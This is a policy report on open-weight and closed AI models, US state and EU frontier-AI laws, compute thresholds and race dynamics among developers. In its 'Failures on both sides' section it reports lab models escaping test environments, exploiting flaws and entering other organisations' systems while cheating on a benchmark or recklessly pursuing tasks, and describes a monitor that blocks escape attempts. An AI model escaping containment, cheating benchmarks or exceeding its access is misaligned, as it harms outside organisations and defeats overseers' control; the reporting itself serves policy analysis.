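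Masnick is right about the effect on competition. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so measures that deprive Chinese labs of chips and answers from stronger models would also leave American startups with weaker models to download. His claim that a crackdown adds nothing to safety is less convincing. Amodei supports one mainly to keep authoritarian governments from overtaking the United States, which safety tests would not do. And an American testing law could not stop a Chinese lab from publishing a dangerous model on a Chinese website. Amodei says testing would have to be global to work, and hopes China would agree because it also fears biological weapons.

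Whether testing would burden smaller developers depends mostly on the exemption. If lawmakers base the threshold on capability and keep it current, a startup that fine-tunes a modest model should be exempt. Second-tier labs could probably manage the tests, since Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for safety work though no American law required it. Deciding what to test is harder, because testers who examine an open-weight model only as published will underestimate the danger. They would also need to try removing its safeguards. Many open models might then fail where closed ones pass. That would reflect a real difference in what people can do with the two kinds of model, though critics would see it as effectively a ban on open models.

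The companies' positions in this dispute closely match their commercial interests. Nvidia, Microsoft and Dell sell the computing or equipment needed to run models, and startups that signed the letter, such as Replit and Perplexity, benefit from cheap models to build on. Google and OpenAI earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, but signing committed them to little because the letter does not ask anyone to publish weights. Anthropic has not published the weights of its own models and competes with cheap Chinese ones. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) puts the company's valuation at $965 billion in May, when it was preparing to go public. Critics also find its objections to copying awkward, since it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

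### Failures on both sides

Central labs had some of the most striking failures of 2026. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* recounts that the intruders Hugging Face was investigating turned out to be OpenAI's models. The models had escaped from a test environment, exploited a previously unknown flaw and entered Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) revealed that the company's models had entered the systems of three organisations. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic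 Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) notes that the models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards so that researchers could measure their full abilities.

The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found only in August while preparing records for METR. Anthropic attributed the incidents only partly to the faulty set-up. It also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they had pursued their tasks recklessly and dismissed evidence that the systems were real. Meta and Google also confirmed such incidents, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

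These cases support the signatories' claim that closed models can fail without outsiders noticing. They also show that a lab with central control of a model can add safeguards after a failure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new program that monitors for attempts to escape a test, blocks the action and alerts a person. Nobody can add such a program to every copy of an open-weight model.

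Open-weight models have contributed to harm on a wider scale. Modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to research cited by Casper and colleagues. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The agency blamed the wide availability of hacking tools "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers give criminals access to closed models, so control over an API does not keep everyone out. The agency did not say how many attacks involved each kind of model, and it noted that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses.

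The apparent danger of open models also depends on when researchers test them. In July, American and British government testers gave Kimi K3 41 tasks in exploiting software flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so 20 times on average. Kimi K3's result was reassuring for only a few weeks, because in August Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which could build complete attacks.

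The startup Character.AI let users, many of them teenagers, hold long conversations with invented characters, and families sued it over the deaths of users who were minors. The company ran the service itself and could filter conversations, check ages and close accounts, so open weights were not the problem. But it barred under-18s from open-ended chats only in November 2025, about a year after the first of these lawsuits. A small company that depends on keeping users engaged has a strong reason to delay such a step. Large companies face similar pressure. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's role in the death.

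When a small startup such as Character.AI fails, its safeguards pass to whoever buys the product, and there may be little money left for the people it harmed. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Attorneys general from 42 states objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In December a buyer won the platform at auction for a little over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI said in its announcement of the sale that the service will continue and that the buyer will receive adult users' data, but not the accounts or data of under-18s.

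These cases do not justify ranking central labs against smaller developers. The central labs' incidents became public mostly because the companies looked for and reported them. A startup with a few employees may never search its records, and nobody collects reports from people who run models privately.

### Ratings of developers' safety practices

Independent ratings do not fill this gap. For the latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Meta came fourth, Z.ai and Alibaba's cloud business ranked below it, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

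The three highest-ranked companies sell mostly closed models, and most of the others are known for publishing weights, which gives some support to the view that central labs take more care. But companies score better on the index if they publish safety plans, have formal governance and answer a survey, all of which are easier with a large policy department. xAI's poor result shows that a rich American lab can neglect safety. Even the leaders did badly on the risks that worry the institute most, and six of the nine companies received an F for their plans to prevent AI from threatening humanity's survival. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI, so it has a reason to draw attention to low grades.

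The index covers no small startups, adapters, independent hosts or community projects. Even its lowest-ranked companies are large developers that train their own models. Someone choosing between two hosts of GLM-5.3, or between two products built on it, cannot learn from the index which one filters harmful requests or responds to reports of abuse.

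## How laws assign safety duties by size and computing power

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that impose safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. These duties fall mainly on whoever trains a model. A company that only hosts someone else's open-weight model has almost none, even if it serves millions of people. Lawmakers therefore need a test that separates the few companies training very large models from the thousands that don't, and that test determines which smaller developers have to comply.

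### Compute, revenue, spending and capability

Laws most often define frontier models by training compute, the amount of computation used to train them, according to Third Way, a centre-left think tank. A developer can work out the figure before training starts, and an inspector can check it against cloud bills and chip records. But training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

A revenue test spares small companies the paperwork. It is easy to apply because companies already keep accounts, but sales don't measure how dangerous a company's models are. A lab with rich investors can train a very large model without any revenue.

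A test based on research spending would cover that lab. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for regulating the large businesses that develop frontier models instead of individual models, because rules based on a model's characteristics may quickly go out of date. American regulators already take this company-level approach in finance and insurance. In July 2025, Anthropic suggested transparency rules for developers with annual revenue of around $100 million, or annual research or capital spending of around $1 billion. Spending is harder to verify than revenue, since a company has some freedom to decide what counts as AI research.

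Measured capability is closest to what lawmakers care about, and the law firm Cravath (2026) includes benchmark results among the possible tests. But nobody knows a model's score until after training, and the score depends on how hard the testers try. An open-weight model may also look safe until someone removes its refusals. California's law directs the officials who review its definitions to favour tests that developers can apply in advance and outsiders can verify. Capability does poorly on both counts, which helps explain why legislatures keep using compute instead.

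### Three similar state laws

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, sets one threshold for computing power and another for revenue. Under its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

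The law covers catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

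New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a much stricter law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 with the amended version of March 2026. The signed version prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required an annual outside audit, and covered models distilled from frontier models. It defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million on compute in total. The amendments dropped all of these provisions and adopted California's two thresholds. According to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page, the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

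Illinois then brought back the audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes it as the third part of an apparently coordinated set. The act uses the same thresholds as the other two states' laws. Auditors may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie their pay to the result.

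| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report on each new frontier model | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Report critical safety incidents | All, within 15 days | All, within 72 hours | All, within 72 hours |
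| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | No specific rule | All frontier developers |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large only | Large only | Large only, from 2028 |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model | Large only | Large only | Large only |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | Large only | Large only | Large only |
| Register with the state and share its costs | No | Large only | Large only, from 2027 |
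| Pay for an annual independent audit | No | No | Large only, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The Illinois fines and whistleblower rules in the table come from the version that passed the Senate, which the Illinois General Assembly also published. All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

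The most important duty is to publish a safety framework, because the company must then follow it. The framework must explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, when it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights. The company still chooses its own limits. None of the three laws lets officials stop a release because a model is too dangerous, although New York and Illinois prohibit large developers from operating a frontier model there without registering.

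*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) similarly describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence that later laws can use. Little of that evidence is public yet. California's annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due to begin in January 2027, and New York's reports start a year later.

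### What remains below the revenue line

A developer that trains above 10²⁶ FLOP but earns less than $500 million still has some duties, including a basic report and incident reporting. The basic report is short, covering the developer's website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages, output types and intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Developers usually publish most of this anyway. Reporting incidents takes more preparation, since under New York or Illinois law a small team would have 72 hours to recognise a reportable event and describe it.

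However, the penalty clauses in all three laws cover only large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that ignored the reporting rules would break the law but would not face the fines in the table. Under SB 53, its employees could still take it to court if it retaliated against them for raising safety concerns.

The states also define incidents narrowly. A critical safety incident involves one of the following:

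- death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The intrusions of 2026, in which central labs' models entered other organisations' systems during tests, may not have met this definition. They caused no known injuries, and reviewers found no attempt at concealment in the cases Anthropic disclosed. A company might therefore have had no duty to report such an intrusion to California.

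### The EU's lower line

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a tenth of the American figure. The Act sets no revenue threshold. As the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) explains, a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate a model below the computing threshold if it has comparable capabilities or reach.

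Some duties begin much lower. Guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 generally treat a model as general-purpose once it has taken more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. Its provider, the company that places it on the EU market, has to do four things:

1. Keep technical documentation for regulators.
2. Give companies that build on the model the information they need.
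3. Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the training content.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. At OpenAI's estimated revenue of $40 billion, 3% is $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation.

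Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, but still need the copyright policy and the summary of training content. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. It requires an open licence and public weights, and the guidelines rule out licences that require some users to agree to separate commercial terms. Kimi K3's licence has such a requirement, so the model would probably not qualify.

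Under the guidelines, a company that fine-tunes another developer's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If it cannot find out the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which costs $4.6–6.9 million at $2–3 per H100-hour. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than this, but a startup running large-scale reinforcement learning might come close.

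### Four developers under both systems

The following developers are invented. All costs assume the same chip prices as before.

- **Central lab:** trains a closed model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and has revenue of $40 billion.
- **Adapter:** a startup with revenue of $5 million that spends about $2,000 on compute (10²¹ FLOP) to fine-tune an open-weight model. The original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
- **New lab:** a startup with revenue of $20 million that uses investors' money to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The run costs $280–420 million.
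- **Community project:** trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP for $1.4–2.1 million and publishes it under an open licence.

| Developer | State laws | EU model rules |
|---|---|---|
| Central lab | All duties in each state | All duties, including those for systemic risk |
| Adapter | None | None |
| New lab | Basic report, incident reports, no false statements, whistleblower protection in two states; no fines for breaking the reporting rules | All duties, including those for systemic risk |
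| Community project | None | Copyright policy and summary of training content |

The two systems agree about the central lab and the adapter. The adapter would become a model provider in the EU only if it used 10²⁵ FLOP, 10,000 times its actual amount. It may still have duties there, such as telling customers that they are talking to a machine, because of what its product does.

The EU and the American states differ most in how they treat the new lab. In the EU it has the same duties as a company with 2,000 times its revenue, while in the American states it can train a model twice the size of the legal threshold without writing a safety framework. This difference matters more because large training runs and large revenues don't always go together. Investors have put billions of dollars into labs that had yet to sell much.

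Some makers of the strongest open-weight models are near the state laws' $500 million revenue threshold. Estimated annualised revenue is $500 million at DeepSeek and higher at Moonshot and Z.ai. The laws use revenue from the previous calendar year, so fast-growing companies get up to a year before the fuller duties apply. Even then, the duties would apply only to companies that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and a state attorney general might struggle to collect a fine in China. The laws do not hold American companies that host these models responsible for them, because the hosts did not train them.

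The wording of some laws could also leave out some smaller developers. Suppose a startup takes an open-weight model that required 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and adds 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning, costing $83–125 million. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the result appears to be a frontier model. But California and New York define a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used", and neither company has used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Illinois leaves out those words, so the startup might count as a frontier developer there. Cooley advises companies that substantially modify frontier models to check whether the law covers them. The EU's rules more clearly cover the startup, because it used more than a third of the original model's compute and the original was already above 10²⁵ FLOP.

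Community projects are well below the thresholds in the American laws, and New York also exempts academic research at its universities. They are closer to the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Apertus, the Swiss universities' model, used 63% of the compute needed to reach it. A version trained with 1.6 times as much compute as Apertus would cross the threshold and lose the open-source exemption, unless the team persuaded the Commission that the model was too weak to pose a systemic risk. That should not be hard, but a university would have to prepare the case.

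### How fixed thresholds age

The Biden administration introduced the 10²⁶ figure in an executive order in 2023. No model reached it until Grok 3 in February 2025. The Center for Data Innovation, whose parent organisation takes money from technology companies, cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The Center argues that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will cover far too many.

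Increasingly capable models also fall below the compute threshold as training methods improve. The table uses the rates given earlier: each year, chips become about 30% more cost-effective and the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 2.8.

| Years from now | Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP | Cost of 10²⁵ FLOP | Compute needed to match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $140–210 million | $14–21 million | 10²⁶ FLOP |
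| 2 | $83–124 million | $8–12 million | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 5 | $38–57 million | $4–6 million | 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP |

If these trends continue, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-FLOP model while staying below even the EU's threshold in a little over two years. After five years, it would need less compute than Marin's latest model used. The five-year figure is uncertain because gains in training methods may slow, but even half that rate of progress would undermine a fixed threshold within a decade.

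Laws that use a compute threshold can treat two models with similar abilities very differently. DeepSeek's R1 took less than half the compute of the EU threshold, while OpenAI's o1, the model DeepSeek wanted R1 to match, may have been well above that threshold.

Distillation can also keep a strong student model well under the threshold. New York removed a clause that would have covered distilled models whatever their size, though such a clause is hard to enforce when developers do not admit to distillation. Reasoning models use much of their compute when they answer questions, but the state laws count only training compute.

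LawAI, a legal think tank, pointed out in comments to California officials that nothing special happens to a model when it crosses a particular number. It added that governments use such lines in every other field and that this one will need regular updates. The laws provide for updates in different ways:

- **California:** The Department of Technology must recommend changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can adopt them.
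- **New York:** The new office that enforces the law can make rules, and from 2028 its annual report can recommend amendments.
- **EU:** The Commission can change the threshold itself, and the Act specifically mentions improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so.

Updating the computing threshold involves a choice about which risks matter. SB 53 directs reviewers to keep the definition focused on models at the frontier. If California raised the threshold fivefold a year to follow the largest runs, a model that the state considered dangerous in 2025 would soon no longer be covered, although it would be no less able to help someone make a weapon. Raising the threshold this way makes more sense for hacking, where defenders can use newer models to protect themselves from older ones, than for biology, where defences take much longer to build.

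The Center for Data Innovation would have the federal testing centre, CAISI, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. This would deal with distillation and efficiency gains, but developers could no longer be sure before training whether the rules would apply. The proposal also calls for consulting the private sector, which would give regulated companies a say in where the threshold is set. A sensible compromise is to use compute to decide who must run tests, and the test results to decide what else they must do. Even if the compute threshold were low, the developer of a harmless model would then have to pay only for testing.

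### Federal proposals

Congress has passed no comparable law. At the federal level, developers of the newest closed models face only a voluntary review before release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus in the states on requiring companies to publish and follow safety frameworks, with examples including bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

The most detailed federal proposal is the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that its rules for frontier models closely follow the three state laws. According to LawAI, the draft would also give CAISI $100 million a year, move it out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and put it in charge of a system of independent auditors.

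OpenAI published its own plan in the same week. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI wants Congress to copy the state laws into federal law and then override the states, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism". OpenAI also wants a stronger CAISI.

| Proposal | Who has the fuller duties | Main duties | Effect on state law | Status |
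|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Transparency, incident reports, regular outside audits | Overrides state laws that specifically regulate model development, for three years | Discussion draft |
| OpenAI's blueprint (June 2026) | Based on the three state laws | State duties in federal law, with a stronger CAISI | Overrides the states | Company proposal |
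| Anthropic's transparency framework (July 2025) | Developers with about $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending | Published safety framework and model reports, whistleblower protection | Written for use by states, Congress or other countries | Company proposal; state laws contain similar duties |

Anthropic has since gone further and asked for compulsory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

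The main dispute is whether federal law should override state law. According to ArcaMax, the federal draft covers state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model. Much of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 regulates development, so the draft would probably suspend large parts of them. A developer would then deal with one regulator instead of three. But if Congress let the federal rules become outdated, states could not respond until the three-year suspension ended.

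All three states already let a developer meet its incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule once officials have approved it. Illinois will accept a federal rule only if it also requires independent audits, which gives Congress a reason to keep the audits.

In December, Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported that nobody had formally introduced the draft. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a separate framework for frontier AI. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that any such framework is worth having only if it overrides state laws. After the November elections, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) predicted that the new Congress would want stricter rules but might face a presidential veto. A modest law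 close to the existing state rules therefore looks more likely than a strict one.

### The dispute over regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Critics suspect this in AI partly because central labs support some of the new laws. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed SB 315, which passed the Illinois House unanimously, according to the Daily Herald. Another, innocent explanation for their support is that the largest labs already published safety frameworks voluntarily, as SB 53 notes, so a law requiring the frameworks adds little burden for these labs and makes less careful rivals publish them too.

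David Sacks objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP will come to cover ordinary startups. He is largely right about cost. A run of that size costs $14–21 million today, which a well-funded startup can already afford, and might cost $4–6 million in five years. The EU has no revenue threshold to protect such a company. The Commission could raise the compute threshold, and the startup could argue that its model is far behind the leaders, but it would need lawyers and test results to do so.

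Still, most startups use an API or fine-tune open weights, and the EU's one-third rule exempts nearly all of them. Sacks's objection therefore applies to a fairly small group of startups and public projects that pre-train their own models and want to offer them in Europe.

This objection is much weaker against the American laws. Their compute threshold is ten times higher, so a training run that crosses it would still cost $38–57 million five years from now. A startup that crossed it would owe only a short report and notice of serious incidents until its revenue passed $500 million, and by then few people would call it an ordinary startup. The number of companies involved would also be smaller than the 200 models Epoch AI projects above the threshold by 2030, because each large lab trains several models.

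Startups reply that these laws can hurt them even when they are exempt. This argument was prominent in 2024, when California considered SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have made developers responsible for preventing catastrophic harm from their models. Startups and investors, including Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, warned that large developers would stop publishing model weights if they were held responsible for how others used them. Small companies would then lose the models they built on, they argued, even though the bill did not regulate most of those companies directly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

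SB 53 is a much weaker test of that warning, because it does not make developers liable for every misuse of their models. Developers have continued to publish the weights of strong models since it took effect, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. But those two models come from Chinese companies, which have less to fear from California than American labs do. Their releases mean that startups still have models to use, but they are little evidence of how the law affects American companies that publish weights.

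The startups' complaint about inconsistent state laws is stronger when applied to AI regulation as a whole than to the frontier laws alone. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* calls for clear national standards. Under the frontier laws, a startup can check one compute figure and learn that it is exempt in all three states. Other state rules depend on how a company uses AI. The Center for Data Innovation mentions rules on automated decisions in Colorado and California, and changes to the Illinois Human Rights Act. A startup that sells hiring software may have to comply with all of these even if it has never trained a model.

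The Great American AI Act would probably do little for that startup, because the draft overrides only laws that specifically regulate model development. It would mainly benefit companies that train frontier models, which could follow one set of duties instead of several sets of state duties.

In August 2026, Amodei responded to the charge of regulatory capture by saying that Anthropic tries to support rules that help challengers by slowing the leading labs and exempting smaller companies. The state laws do favor smaller companies. A challenger with $499 million in revenue can train the same model as Anthropic without writing a safety framework or, from 2028, paying for an Illinois audit.

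But the advantage is tiny. Anthropic, with an estimated $65 billion in annualised revenue, takes in $1 million, California's maximum fine, in about eight minutes. Staff time and audits will cost more than that, though probably not enough to affect how much compute a central lab can buy. Rules this light do little to protect the leaders or slow them down.

Second-tier labs just above the revenue line have the strongest grounds for complaint. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but only about 0.01% for OpenAI. The smaller company also takes on all the added duties at once when it crosses the line. Lawmakers could ease this burden by phasing in the duties or by dividing regulators' costs according to revenue. New York and Illinois already charge large developers "pro rata" shares, but the New York law does not specify what the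 shares are based on.

Amodei's argument does not hold in the EU, where a challenger with hardly any revenue has the same duties as the leader once its model crosses the threshold. The argument would also weaken if Congress adopted the compulsory tests he now favours, because a good test costs about the same for a small company's model as for a large one's. He would exempt less capable models, so the effect on small companies would depend on where officials set that limit and how often they revised it.

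Exempting smaller companies reduces safety. GLM-5.3 showed that a developer far smaller than the central labs can soon match some of their most dangerous capabilities. California's legislature anticipated this in SB 53, which states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

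## Whether few developers or many are safer

Exempting small companies from safety duties makes it easier for new developers to catch up with the central labs. Some researchers think each additional developer of very powerful AI makes a disaster more likely. Others think the greater danger is that a few organisations will control such AI.

Both sides often treat three separate questions as one: how many organisations train the strongest models, how many people may use them, and how many parties can block a training run or a release. The three numbers can differ greatly. A few central labs train models that more than a billion people use, while a single international project might need the approval of ten governments to train anything.

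### How competition affects caution

Developers in a race have a reason to cut corners. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of this, in which several teams compete to build the first extremely powerful AI. It works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
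3. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, because precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

The number e measures enmity. At 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters. When μ is low, a weak team can win by taking risks, but when it is high, taking risks gives a team little advantage.

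Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. The extra risk, ε, costs the team something only if it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. The team stops cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

s × e / μ = 1 / n, which gives s = μ / (e × n)

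If the result is above 1, every team chooses total safety. Otherwise, adding teams reduces safety because each team becomes less likely to win. It therefore has less to lose by taking risks, while the benefit of overtaking the others stays the same.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of a disaster when e is 0.5, calculated from their formulas.

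| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

The risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. When they know everyone's, the leader can be only as cautious as its lead over the runner-up allows. That lead averages a third of the whole range of capability with two teams, and a sixth with five. Adding teams reduces the risk only when each team knows just its own capability and skill matters a lot, because then only weak teams take risks, and with five teams a weak one rarely wins.

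In 2013 the three researchers thought the real situation was close to the first row, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. The last row probably describes 2026 better. Central labs publish benchmark scores and can test each other's released models, although they know less about their rivals' internal models.

Reducing the enmity between teams, like removing competitors, can lower the risk. With μ at 1 and full knowledge, cutting enmity among five teams from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the chance of a disaster from 67% to 45%, almost as much as removing three of the teams. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

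The model assumes that the race ends when one team finishes, so a second team cannot cause a disaster a few months later. It also assumes that no regulator intervenes and that a reputation for safety never helps a team win. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that real labs sometimes accept a delay that a pure race would discourage. Most importantly for smaller developers, n counts only teams that might finish first, which might include a second-tier lab but not a startup that fine-tunes someone else's model. The race model therefore supports limiting how many organisations train the strongest models, but not how many adapt them.

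### When one release is enough

A developer can also do harm without racing anybody. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Any of them can take an action alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and each estimates whether it would do more good than harm. Some estimates will be too optimistic and others too pessimistic. If the action is harmful, most members will see that, but the most optimistic can still go ahead. The larger the group, the more likely it is that someone will misjudge the action badly enough to take it.

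If each of n independent actors has a probability p of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each actor has a 2% chance of getting the decision wrong, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with five actors and about 87% with a hundred. Errors of ordinary size are enough to create this risk. In one of the paper's examples, the harm is as large as a typical error of judgement. Each actor then has a 16% chance of getting the decision wrong, and with four actors the chance of the harmful outcome is about 50%.

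Publishing a model's weights fits this description well, because one developer can make that choice for everyone and nobody can undo it. An older case involved the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each had chosen to keep the secret. The staff of a magazine, the *Progressive*, believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism and printed it. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publishing it was a mistake. They are surer that Thomas Austin made a mistake when he released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, thinking they could do little harm.

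The simple formula goes wrong when its assumptions do. The table keeps the 2% chance per decision and changes one thing at a time.

| Situation | Chance of at least one harmful release |
|---|---|
| 100 independent actors | 87% |
| 100 actors in 20 groups, where members of a group always agree | 33% |
| 100 actors, but only five can build the model | 10% |
| 100 actors, but someone stops nine in ten attempts | 18% |
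| Five actors who each face 20 such decisions | 87% |

Actors are not independent when they rely on the same safety tests or follow each other's example. Most smaller developers also cannot train a model with the most dangerous abilities, so the third case is closest to the present. Falling training costs may eventually change that and close the governance window that Gundlach and colleagues describe. The fourth case requires an authority that can act before publication in every country with a capable developer. The last case shows that having only a handful of labs does not guarantee safety, because a few developers that release new models every few months soon make a hundred decisions.

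Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 resembled the unilateralist's curse in some ways, because Anthropic had judged a model with comparable hacking abilities too dangerous for general sale. But Z.ai may have weighed the risks correctly. It also had commercial reasons to publish. Bostrom and colleagues deliberately exclude such self-interest from their analysis, though it would make the problem worse.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that the result depends on naive actors. A more careful developer would notice that its choice matters only if everyone else has decided against publishing, which is evidence that publishing is a bad idea. Suppose 15 people each judge a paper correctly 75% of the time. If they all act on their own opinion, at least one of them will publish a harmful paper 99% of the time. If they all reason like the careful developer, each person with a favourable opinion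 publishes only about 15% of the time, and the chance that a harmful paper is published falls to 43%. However, the group also fails to publish a beneficial paper 18% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues had already proposed this kind of caution, along with two other remedies. Actors can share their evidence before deciding, or they can keep their own opinion but follow a vote, a law or an agreed procedure. American microbiologists took the last approach in 1974, when they stopped experiments with recombinant DNA until a conference could agree on guidelines. Central labs could do something similar more easily than thousands of scattered developers, who may not know who else faces the same decision.

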